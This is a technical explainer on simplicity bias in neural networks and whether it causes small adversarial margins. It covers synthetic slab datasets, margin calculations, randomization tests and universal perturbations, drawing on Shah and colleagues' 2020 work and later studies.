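# Simplicity bias as a cause of small adversarial margins in trained classifiers

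## What do "simple feature", "margin" and "simplicity bias" mean?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit their data with a simple function or feature when more complex ones would fit equally well. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to a person, that makes a trained classifier change its answer. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that simplicity bias helps make classifiers vulnerable to these perturbations. They argued that a network using only one simple feature places the boundary between its classes very close to the data, so a small change can move an input across it.

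### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072. With two classes, the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. A neural network computes a single number $f(x)$, the score, from the input, and the classifier outputs +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the score is zero.

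The boundary of a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, is flat, so it is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A neural network passes the input through several layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at angles.

The weights in those sums come from gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the training examples. A usual choice is $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, which is close to zero when the score $f(x)$ has the right sign and is large in magnitude. At each step, the algorithm computes how changing each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a random batch of examples at each step.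 A large network usually has many settings of its weights that classify every training example correctly, and their decision boundaries can lie in quite different places.

### Distance to the boundary

The input-space margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the decision boundary, that is, the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches it:

$$m(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) = 0 \,\}$$

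The margin of a whole dataset is the smallest $m(x)$ among its points. In what follows "margin" without further qualification means this distance. Robust accuracy is the share of points that the classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the label assigned to } \hat{x} \text{ is } y\}\Big]$$

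At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. A single stray point near the boundary can give the dataset a tiny margin while barely changing robust accuracy. An exact search over all permitted perturbations is rarely feasible in large networks, so experimenters run an attack algorithm instead. Accuracy under this attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Both definitions depend on the norm $\|\cdot\|$, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. A perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values of a small photograph by 0.01 has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.01 and $\ell_2$ size of about 0.55, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

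The norm also affects how much using many features increases a classifier's margin. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates, each equal to the label, +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1 in either norm. A classifier that adds up all 100 has an $\ell_2$ margin of 10 but an $\ell_\infty$ margin of only 1, because the smallest change that reaches its decision boundary moves every coordinate by 1. The argument that relying on one feature reduces the margin is therefore clearest in $\ell_2$.

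### The other margin

A second quantity goes by the same name. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, work with the output margin, which is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ on the training set: a score, with no distance in it. Since anyone can inflate a score by scaling up the weights, they divide by a power of the weight norm. If multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the score by $c^L$, the normalized output margin is

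$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \, y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^{L}}$$

A toy network shows the difference. Take two training points, $x = 1$ with label +1 and $x = -1$ with label −1, and the network $f(x) = a \cdot w \cdot x$, which has two weights and $L = 2$:

- $a = 1,\ w = 1$: the input-space margin is 1 and the normalized output margin is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$.
- $a = 4,\ w = 1/4$: the input-space margin is 1 and the normalized output margin is $1/(16 + 1/16) \approx 0.06$.

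The two networks compute the same function and have the same boundary, yet one normalized output margin is eight times the other. The output margin is easy to confuse with the distance to the boundary because, for a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with a single layer of weights, the normalized output margin is exactly the $\ell_2$ distance. With a hidden layer, the two are not equal in general. Papers on simplicity bias use "margin" for both. Shah and colleagues mean the distance, while *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the margin as the minimum of $y f(x)$. Theorems that gradient descent maximizes the margin of a neural network are about the output margin.

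### From a virtue to a suspect

Simplicity bias was first used to explain why neural networks generalize. A network with far more weights than training examples can memorize images with random labels, yet the same network, trained on the true labels, classifies new images well. Several groups proposed that this is because training favors simple functions over memorization.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced some of the labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with random ones. The networks reached their best accuracy on held-out images before they had fitted the random labels, so the group concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. They measured complexity by the share of data points that have a differently classified point within a small $\ell_\infty$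 box around them. By this measure, a simple classifier has few data points near its boundary, which is nearly the opposite of what Shah and colleagues later associated with simplicity.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They calculated the information that the network's predictions carry about the label, and how much of it disappears once the linear classifier's predictions are known. In telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's information at the end of the first phase of training, while a random classifier equally informative about the label accounted for 31 per cent. The networks went on to learn more complicated functions and kept what the linear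 classifier had got right. Nakkiran and colleagues add that the decision boundary in this early phase need not be linear and may be very complex.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, located the bias in the network before any training. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights of a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function each setting computed. A few functions came up very often and most hardly ever, with estimated probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions had short descriptions, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is roughly the size to which a compression program can shrink a function's table of outputs. If simple functions occupy most of the space of weights, almost any training method will tend to find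 one.

Shah and colleagues agreed that networks have a simplicity bias but disputed that it is beneficial. Earlier theory had shown that gradient descent on a linear model with separable classes finds the boundary farthest from the data. If the same held for neural networks, they would be robust, but real networks are not. Shah and colleagues also claimed that the bias can be stronger than earlier work had suggested. The networks of Nakkiran and colleagues learned a linear rule first and more complex ones later, but on the datasets that Shah and colleagues built, the finished network relied on the simplest feature alone.

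### Counting linear pieces

To test such a claim, they needed to define "simple". They treat a coordinate of the input, or a block of coordinates, as a feature, and measure its simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A coordinate needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below. It needs $k-1$ pieces if the classes occupy $k$ alternating intervals, which is called a $k$-slab. A 5-slab is therefore simpler than a 7-slab but more complex than a linear coordinate.

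Their example is a classifier that tells white swans from bears. A nearly linear rule based on colour is correct on most images but fails on polar bears. Shape predicts the label almost perfectly but requires a complicated nonlinear rule. A feature's simplicity is therefore separate from how well it predicts the label, and the simpler of two features may well be the worse predictor.

The definition is exact for synthetic data, where the designer knows the coordinates. A photograph, however, is not divided into colour and shape coordinates, and nobody has counted the linear pieces that "shape" requires. Morwani and colleagues give a definition that does not require naming features. They say a model shows simplicity bias when three conditions hold: its output depends almost entirely on the projection of the input onto a subspace of far fewer than $d$ dimensions; replacing the rest of the input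 with the corresponding part of another example barely changes the output; and a separate model trained only on the rest of the input still reaches high accuracy. The last condition rules out the possibility that the model is merely discarding noise.

### Measures that rank features differently

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how easily features can be read from untrained image networks. They trained a single linear layer to predict each feature from the internal activations and recorded its accuracy. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When two of these features predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented the one that had been easier to read before training much more strongly. This measure depends on both the architecture and the data, unlike the count of linear pieces, which depends only on the data.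 The order also does not hold for every dataset. For example, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are known to classify mainly by texture rather than shape.

Networks can favour one of two features even when both have the same number of pieces. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built inputs from two features that each need a single threshold. One feature was right 85 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, and they multiplied the less reliable one by 64. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the amplified feature more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models showed little of this bias. Hermann and colleagues call this property of the amplified feature availability. The result complicates the link to adversarial perturbations, because amplifying a feature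 also moves the classes farther apart along it. A network that prefers the amplified feature is unreliable when the correlation breaks, but an attack on that feature needs a longer perturbation.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, relate availability to learning speed. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another, and its eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs. In very wide networks trained with squared error, the error along each pattern shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the training time and $\lambda$ the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. For linear networks and clustered data, Lim and colleagues show that clusters with more training examples have larger eigenvalues. So a feature can be easy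 to learn because most examples have it, which the number of linear pieces does not measure.

Other measures of simplicity use frequency. By these measures, a function is simple if its output oscillates slowly as the input changes. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves fit the slow waves first, even when the fast ones have larger amplitude. Stretching a coordinate, as a change of units can, lowers a function's frequency along it but doesn't change its number of pieces. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, separate this function frequency from image frequency, which describes how quickly brightness varies across a picture. They also noted that researchers disagreed about whether simple or complex functions are more robust. Some argued that smooth functions have guaranteed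 robustness, while others, including Shah and colleagues, argued that a robust model has to be more complex than a fragile one. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a boundary with many pieces can wind between the classes far from both while the score still changes slowly around every data point.

In more recent work on large models, the result depended on how simplicity bias was measured. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, took a model from CLIP, OpenAI's family of models that match images to text, and made its activation functions progressively smoother, which should strengthen the bias. An existing measure, the variation of the score along a straight path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout. Their own measure, the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image content to its sensitivity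 to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

### The claim under examination

The claim has three steps and depends on the number of linear pieces. Shah and colleagues proposed it for datasets they designed and only conjectured that it holds elsewhere.

1. Training settles on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even where other features predict it as well or better.
2. The trained network ignores the remaining features. A mere preference would not do, because a network that gives the others some weight keeps part of the distance they provide.
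3. The decision boundary therefore lies close to the data, and small perturbations of the one feature in use flip the prediction. The "therefore" holds only if the ignored features would have pushed the boundary farther away, which depends on the norm and on how far apart the classes lie along each feature.

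## How are the test datasets built, and how large a margin do they allow?

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they set the distance between the classes along each coordinate, so they could calculate how much margin a classifier loses by ignoring a feature. This calculation isn't possible for photographs, because nobody knows how far apart the classes lie along a given feature.

### The building blocks

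Each coordinate of the synthetic data is one of three types of block. A block has a width $B$, which is the largest value the coordinate can take, and an effective margin $\gamma$, which sets the gap between the classes as a fraction of $B$. The defaults are $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

In the linear block, positive examples are distributed uniformly between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. The gap between the classes is 0.2 wide, and a threshold at zero is 0.1 from the nearest possible point.

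The noisy linear block does the same for 90 per cent of the examples and scatters the other 10 per cent uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their label. A threshold gets half of those right, so the best accuracy from this coordinate is 95 per cent. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two shares, which would put the best accuracy at 55 per cent. The reported results match the 95 per cent version.)

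In a $k$-slab block the $k$ intervals have equal width,

$$w_k = \frac{2B\,(1-(k-1)\gamma)}{k},$$

and gaps of $2B\gamma$ separate them. At the defaults a 5-slab has intervals 0.24 wide. One class occupies the interval from −0.12 to 0.12 and the two outermost ones, from 0.76 to 1 and from −1 to −0.76. The other class occupies the two in between, from 0.32 to 0.56 and its mirror image. The gaps are again 0.2 wide.

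Shah and colleagues also place points from the class that occupies the outermost pair of slabs in that pair with probability 1/4 in a 5-slab and 1/8 in a 7-slab. This gives the two classes the same variance, and both have mean zero, so a network cannot separate them by the average or spread of a slab coordinate.

### The datasets

Given the label, Shah and colleagues draw each coordinate independently of the others. Unless stated otherwise, the inputs have 50 coordinates.

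- **LMS-5** has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slabs, with 50,000 training examples. LMS-7 has 7-slabs instead.
- **Noisy LMS-7** has one noisy linear coordinate and 49 clean 7-slabs, with 40,000 examples. Here the simplest feature is also the least accurate.
- **MS-(5,7)** has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, so no coordinate is linear.
- **MS-5** has 50 5-slabs, all equally simple, and 50,000 examples.
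- **AdvMS-(5,7)** has 20 coordinates and 6,000 examples. Ten coordinates are 5-slabs with $\gamma = 0.05$ and ten are 7-slabs with $\gamma = 0.15$, so the more complex features have the wider gaps.
- **LSN** (linear, slab, noise) is a stripped-down version for proofs. The first coordinate equals the label. The second is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1, at random, for positive ones, which makes it a 3-slab. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise.
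- **MNIST-CIFAR** stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, the other the digit 1 with a truck. There are 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 64 by 32 pixels in three colour channels. Two variants use other pairs: 1 with a car against 4 with a truck, and 0 with an aeroplane against 1 with a ship.

Shah and colleagues chose sample sizes large enough for networks to learn the slabs to full accuracy once the simplest coordinate is removed. A lack of data therefore does not explain why a network ignores the slabs when that coordinate is present.

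Before training, they multiply every synthetic input by a random rotation matrix. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) did the same with a similar dataset in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, explaining that a network might otherwise favour directions aligned with single input coordinates. Rotation preserves all $\ell_2$ distances, so the margins below can be calculated in the unrotated coordinates.

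### The largest margin on LMS-5

A classifier that gets every point right has a margin of at most half the distance between the closest opposite-class points, because its boundary must cross the straight line segment joining them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves that some classifier reaches this limit. If the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearer class has a margin of at least $r$. A data point that moves by less than $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from the other, so its label stays the same. The same argument applies to a classifier restricted to some of the coordinates, with distances measured along those coordinates.

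On LMS-5, a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate can reach a margin of 0.1. Opposite-class points differ by at least 0.2 on each of the 50 coordinates, so they are at least $\sqrt{50 \times 0.2^2} \approx 1.41$ apart, and a classifier that uses all the coordinates can reach a margin of half that distance, 0.71. Shah and colleagues say, without giving constants, that the margin of a classifier averaging one rule per coordinate grows as $\sqrt{d}$, while a perturbation of constant size defeats a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate. With their default blocks, the margin is $0.1\sqrt{d}$ and the perturbation size is 0.1.

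A simple function achieves the larger margin. It is the sum, over all 50 coordinates, of the distance to the nearest threshold, counted as positive on the positive side and negative on the negative side. At any data point the sum has the right sign and a size of at least $50 \times 0.1 = 5$. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $t$ changes it by at most $t\sqrt{50}$, so the sum cannot reach zero before $t = 5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.71$. Each 5-slab contributes a zigzag with three bends, and a ReLU unit makes one bend, so a network with one hidden layer of about 150 units can compute the sum exactly. Many of the networks in the experiments have only 100 units, which is enough to compute the sum over the linear coordinate and 32 of the slabs, for a margin of 0.57.

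The sevenfold difference compares the points closest to each boundary. The linear coordinate runs from 0.1 to 1, so the average point is 0.55 from the threshold at zero. A perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 flips very few points, and one of length 0.71 still leaves about a third of them correctly classified. Under the sum of signed distances, which uses all the features, a typical point is about 1.24 from the boundary, a little more than twice as far.

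The rotation also changes the comparison in $\ell_\infty$. Before the rotation, both classifiers have an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.1, since adding coordinates with equal gaps does not raise it. Afterward, the linear feature is spread over all 50 inputs, so a perturbation can change every input slightly in the damaging direction, and the margin of the linear-only classifier falls to about 0.018. The classifier that uses all the features keeps a margin of at least 0.1, since a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size $t$ has $\ell_2$ length at most $t\sqrt{50}$. On the rotated data, relying on only the linear feature therefore gives a smaller margin in both norms.

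### LSN, where the slab adds little

In LSN the two classes are 2 apart on the linear coordinate and 1 apart on the slab coordinate. The linear coordinate alone allows a margin of at most 1. Using both coordinates allows a margin of up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$, so a classifier that ignores the slab loses about a tenth of the available margin.

Shah and colleagues write that a large-margin network should give the two coordinates equal weight. The score $x_1 + |x_2| - 0.5$ weights them equally and gives a margin of 1.06. The largest margin comes from $2x_1 + |x_2| - 0.5$, which gives the linear coordinate twice the weight.

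This matters because their theorem is about LSN. It shows that gradient descent on a small network ends up using the linear coordinate and almost nothing of the slab. As stated, it is evidence that training ignores a useful feature, but only weak evidence that the boundary ends up unnecessarily close to the data. They add that the result holds even when the linear coordinate separates the classes by much less than the slab does. For example, if the slab took the values 0 and ±10, the linear coordinate would still give a margin of 1, while using both would give 5.1.

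### AdvMS-(5,7), where the published margins differ

For AdvMS-(5,7) the block definitions put opposite-class points at least 0.1 apart on each 5-slab and 0.3 apart on each 7-slab. Half the smallest distance is then

- $0.05\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$ with the ten 5-slabs alone, and
- $\sqrt{10 \times 0.05^2 + 10 \times 0.15^2} = 0.5$ with all 20 coordinates.

Shah and colleagues give 0.30 and approximately 0.62, without a derivation.

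One possible reason is that the smaller figures describe the worst pair that could occur, and a finite sample is unlikely to contain a pair at the edge of its slabs on every coordinate. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction about their theorem, which covers all the points a distribution can produce, while any measurement covers only the points in a dataset.

The block definitions are enough to estimate the size of this effect. A sample of 6,000 points contains about 9 million opposite-class pairs. A large-deviation approximation, which estimates the probability of an unusually small sum, gives the distance within which one of these pairs should fall. Half that distance is about 0.38 for the 5-slabs alone and about 0.67 for all 20 coordinates.

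Finite sampling thus raises both margins well above the worst case, to values higher than the published ones. A sample of between 200,000 and 450,000 points would match the published margins, but the description of the experiment doesn't mention one of that size. Using all the features still gives the larger margin, at least double in the published figures and roughly triple in the worst case. The mismatch with the published margins does affect how to interpret a perturbation budget. No classifier can withstand every perturbation of length 0.62 at every point the distribution could produce, but the points that make this impossible are so rare that a test set would hardly ever contain one.

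### How many features, and on what scale

All these cases follow one formula. If $g_i$ is half the gap between the classes along coordinate $i$, a classifier that uses the set $S$ of coordinates can reach

$$m_S = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} g_i^2}$$

in the worst case. The features it ignores matter through their number and through the size of their gaps.

| Dataset | Simplest feature(s) only | All features | Ratio |
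|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5, MS-(5,7) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| MS-5, using one slab | 0.10 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Noisy LMS-7 | 0, with 5% errors | 0.70 | – |
| AdvMS-(5,7), worst case | 0.16 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| LSN | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

A classifier that uses only the linear coordinate has a margin of 0.10. Using all the coordinates would raise the margin only to 0.14 with one 5-slab coordinate, but to 1.58 with 249, the largest number that Shah and colleagues tried.

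Using many features adds little margin when the simple feature has a large enough scale. If the linear coordinate of LMS-5 is multiplied by 10 and the 49 slabs are left unchanged, the linear coordinate alone gives a margin of 1.0 and all 50 features together give 1.22. If it is multiplied by 50 instead, the margins are 5.0 and 5.05, so a classifier that ignores 49 perfectly predictive features loses 1 per cent of the available margin. Scaling does not change how simple the linear coordinate is. Extreme simplicity bias therefore produces a small margin only when the simple feature also has a small gap compared with the features the classifier ignores.

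MNIST-CIFAR may be closer to the stretched case than to LMS-5. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between differently labelled training images, and found 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. These figures cover all ten classes of each set, so differently labelled digits and photographs in MNIST-CIFAR are at least as far apart, provided the pixels keep the same scale. Half the smallest distance is a guaranteed margin, which is about 0.37 for the digit alone and 0.11 for the photograph alone. The $\ell_\infty$ distance between two stacked images is the larger of the distances between their halves, so a classifier that ignores the photograph loses little or none of the guaranteed $\ell_\infty$ margin. In $\ell_2$ the squared distances between the halves add, and the photograph could contribute more.

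### Testing which features a network uses

The margin calculation describes what a classifier could do. To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues break the link between some coordinates and the label and see how this affects the predictions. For a set $S$ of coordinates, such as the linear coordinate of LMS-5, and the set $S^c$ of all the others, the test works as follows.

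1. Take a test example and draw a second one at random, without regard to its label.
2. Overwrite the $S$ coordinates of the first example with those of the second, and keep the first example's label. Since the rotation mixes the coordinates, this has to happen before it.
3. Do this for the whole test set, run the network, and record its accuracy, its AUC and its scores.
4. Repeat with $S^c$ in place of $S$.

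The AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve. For each threshold on the score, precision is the share of examples above it that are positive, and recall is the share of positive examples that lie above it. The area is 1 if every positive example scores higher than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the label and the classes are equally common.

If a network relies only on $S$, randomizing $S$ lowers its accuracy and AUC to 0.5, and randomizing $S^c$ changes neither. Shah and colleagues also ask that the network's scores look like the original scores shuffled between the classes when $S$ is randomized, and stay practically identical to the originals when $S^c$ is randomized.

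The condition on the scores is needed because accuracy can miss a weak dependence. For example, a classifier on LMS-5 could score each point by its signed distance on the linear coordinate plus 0.006 times the sum of its signed distances on the 49 slabs. The slab part never exceeds 0.1, so the linear coordinate always determines the predicted class. The accuracies are exactly 0.5 and 1.0, as they would be for a classifier that ignored the slabs, but the margin is 0.13 instead of 0.10.

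The opposite error is also possible. The classifier that adds up all 50 signed distances equally keeps perfect accuracy when the linear coordinate is randomized, because the slabs outweigh it. Its accuracy falls to 0.5 when the slabs are randomized, because all 49 replacements come from the same second example and have the same sign. Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier seems to ignore the linear coordinate, even though its scores shift when that coordinate changes.

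Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead measured the length of the shortest perturbation within a chosen subspace that changes the prediction. A long one means that the network hardly responds to that part of the input. Their synthetic data had one coordinate that carried the label and 99 coordinates of noise. For a network trained on these data, the median length was 102 within a three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to the informative coordinate, but only 28 within a random three-dimensional subspace, which always overlaps with that coordinate a little. Both methods therefore require knowing the directions of the features in advance. These are known for the synthetic datasets, and for MNIST-CIFAR the division into two halves is known.

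## Do trained networks rely only on the simplest feature?

On the datasets described above, networks trained in the ordinary way use only the simplest feature. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with their randomization test. On the synthetic data, they trained fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives all the inputs; convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input; and recurrent networks (GRUs), which process the input piece by piece and keep a running memory. Each had one or two layers. SGD training stopped when the loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 passes through the data. On MNIST-CIFAR, they trained four standard image networks.

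| Dataset | Networks | AUC, simplest feature randomized | AUC, all other features randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, three class pairings | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The MS-(5,7) row shows that the networks' preference for simple features extends beyond flat boundaries. With no linear coordinate available, they learned the four thresholds of the single 5-slab coordinate and ignored 49 coordinates that needed six thresholds each.

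The scores show the same pattern as the AUC. In a fully connected network with 100 hidden units, randomizing every complex feature left the distribution of scores practically unchanged. This is a demanding test because in half of the cases the replacement slabs come from an example with the opposite label, so 49 features contradict the linear coordinate at once.

The number of ignored features made no difference either. A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, still had an AUC of 1.0 after the complex features were resampled, but only 0.5 after the simple one was. A network trained on one linear coordinate and one 7-slab also ignored the slab.

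When the simplest coordinate is removed, these networks learn the slabs to 100 per cent accuracy from the same number of examples, so the slabs are not too hard for them. The corresponding control for MNIST-CIFAR is weaker. GoogLeNet separates cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it sees only the photographs, while the digits allow 100 per cent. The digit is therefore both the simpler feature and the better predictor, and a network that ignores the photograph loses no accuracy.

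### Changes that made little difference

Shah and colleagues then varied the training of small fully connected networks to see whether the result depended on a particular recipe.

- **Activation and optimizer.** They combined four activation functions (ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU and tanh) with three optimizers (SGD, and Adam and RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight). On LMS-7 and MS-(5,7), the AUC with the simplest feature randomized lay between 0.495 and 0.502 for all 24 combinations.
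- **Regularization.** Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Dropout rates of 5 and 10 per cent, with weight decay as strong as 0.01, left this AUC at 0.50.
- **Initialization.** Multiplying the random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, under two common initialization schemes, gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

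Reliance on the linear coordinate weakened only when training started from a network that already used slabs. All these checks used networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. The experiments on image networks varied the pairing of classes but used a single training recipe.

The direction of a feature can also matter. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes an experiment with one linear and one nonlinear feature. The nonlinear feature always lay in directions that the architecture learns easily, while the linear one moved from an easy direction to progressively harder ones. When both were in easy directions, the network used only the linear feature, and its accuracy on the nonlinear one was no better than guessing. As the linear feature moved into harder directions, the network relied increasingly on the nonlinear one. The slab experiments could not have revealed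 this effect, because their random rotation means that simple and complex coordinates do not differ systematically in direction. In photographs, a simple feature may well lie in a direction that a particular architecture learns poorly.

### When the simple feature is the worse predictor

In Noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate allows at most 95 per cent accuracy and the 7-slabs allow 100, so a network that ignores the slabs makes avoidable errors even on unperturbed test data.

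Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each size they tried 180 combinations of learning rate (five values), batch size (four), weight decay (three) and momentum (three), and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. (One of the six selected settings they list has a learning rate of 1.0, which is not on the grid they describe.) Training ran for up to 10 million updates.

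The six selected networks had test accuracies between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent, which fell to just under 50 per cent when the linear coordinate was randomized. Networks of the same sizes trained on the 7-slabs alone reached about 100 per cent. The group adds that a failed search does not rule out that some version of SGD could learn the slabs here.

The training accuracies, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, complicate the claim that these networks use only the linear coordinate. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training points lie near zero on that coordinate and have random labels. When these points are sorted by that coordinate, the label changes roughly 2,000 times. A network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units could change its prediction at most 201 times if it used only that coordinate. The network of this size misclassified only about 80 training points, so it must have used the other coordinates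 to memorize individual points.

This memorization did not help on new data, so the networks had not learned the slab rule. They had fitted about 2,000 exceptions individually, although any one of the 49 slabs would have accounted for all of them. "Invariant to the complex features" is therefore too strong a description of these networks. Weight decay above 0.0005 prevented the memorization, but accuracy was then 95 per cent on both training and test data, which is what the linear coordinate gives by itself.

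### What universal perturbations attack

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the predictions on many inputs when added to each of them. Shah and colleagues computed such perturbations, limited in $\ell_2$ length, for normally trained networks and measured the share of the length budget used on the simplest feature. The share was 99.6 per cent for the linear coordinate of LMS-5, 99.9 per cent for the 5-slab of MS-(5,7) and 99.3 per cent for the digit in MNIST-CIFAR, where they attacked a DenseNet121.

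On the synthetic data, the perturbations for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were nearly the same. This may explain why a perturbation computed for one network often causes errors in another. If different architectures all rely on the same simplest feature, they would be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

The LMS-5 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a universal attack with a small budget would concentrate on the linear coordinate even if the network used all 50 features equally. A universal perturbation moves every input by the same amount. Shifting the linear coordinate brings every example of one class closer to the threshold, whereas a small shift of a slab coordinate moves roughly as many examples away from a threshold as towards one, so the effects cancel on average. In MS-(5,7), every coordinate is a symmetric slab and none has this advantage,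 so we would not expect an attack on a network that used them all to put 99.9 per cent of its budget on one.

These percentages describe a perturbation's direction, and its effect also depends on its length. The block definitions show how much length an attack needs when a network uses one coordinate and places its thresholds in the middle of the gaps:

- On a 5-slab, a shift of 0.34 moves every interval across a threshold except the outermost one on the side towards which the points move. That interval holds one sixteenth of the data, so accuracy falls to about 6 per cent.
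- On a linear coordinate, a shift that pushes one class towards the threshold pushes the other away from it. Accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent, and reaching that level takes a shift of length 1.

The two coordinates have equally wide gaps, so the closest points are equally near the boundary. But the network that uses the linear coordinate is far harder to fool with a single perturbation.

### From reliance to distance

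The randomization experiments measure reliance, that is, which coordinates determine a prediction. They do not measure the distance to the boundary, but for the synthetic data they imply an upper limit on it.

If the linear coordinate of a positive LMS-5 example is changed from $x_1$ to −0.1 and its 49 slab coordinates are left unchanged, the network classifies the new input as negative, because its predictions follow the linear coordinate regardless of the slabs. The boundary must therefore cross the segment between the two inputs, so the original example is at most $x_1 + 0.1$ from the boundary. This upper bound is 0.2 for the positive examples with the smallest $x_1$ and 0.65 for an average one. The classifier that sums the signed distances over all the features keeps every example at least 0.71 from its boundary.

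The same argument gives a stronger result for MS-(5,7). No point on a 5-slab is more than 0.44 from an interval of the opposite class, so if a classifier ignores the complex features, a perturbation of length 0.44 or less can flip its prediction on every example. A classifier using all 50 coordinates could withstand any perturbation shorter than 0.71. On this dataset, ignoring the complex features has the effect on robustness that Shah and colleagues claim.

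There is no such limit for MNIST-CIFAR, because turning a 0 into a 1 takes a large change to the digit. The group attacked normally trained MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 models with perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.3, and accuracy fell to at most 0.1 per cent. Nearly every image was therefore within 0.3 of the decision boundary.

If the pixels keep their original scale, the digit alone allows an $\ell_\infty$ margin of about 0.37, so ignoring the photograph cannot be the whole reason for this result. These networks would then be fragile because their boundary runs too close to the zeros and ones. The experiment confirms that the networks rely on the digit and have a small margin, but not that this reliance causes the small margin.

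### Repetitions since 2020

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a four-layer fully connected network, but replaced one half of the image with a half from the opposite class rather than resampling it at random. After ordinary training, swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100 per cent and swapping the photographs left the error unchanged, as expected of a network that uses only the digit.

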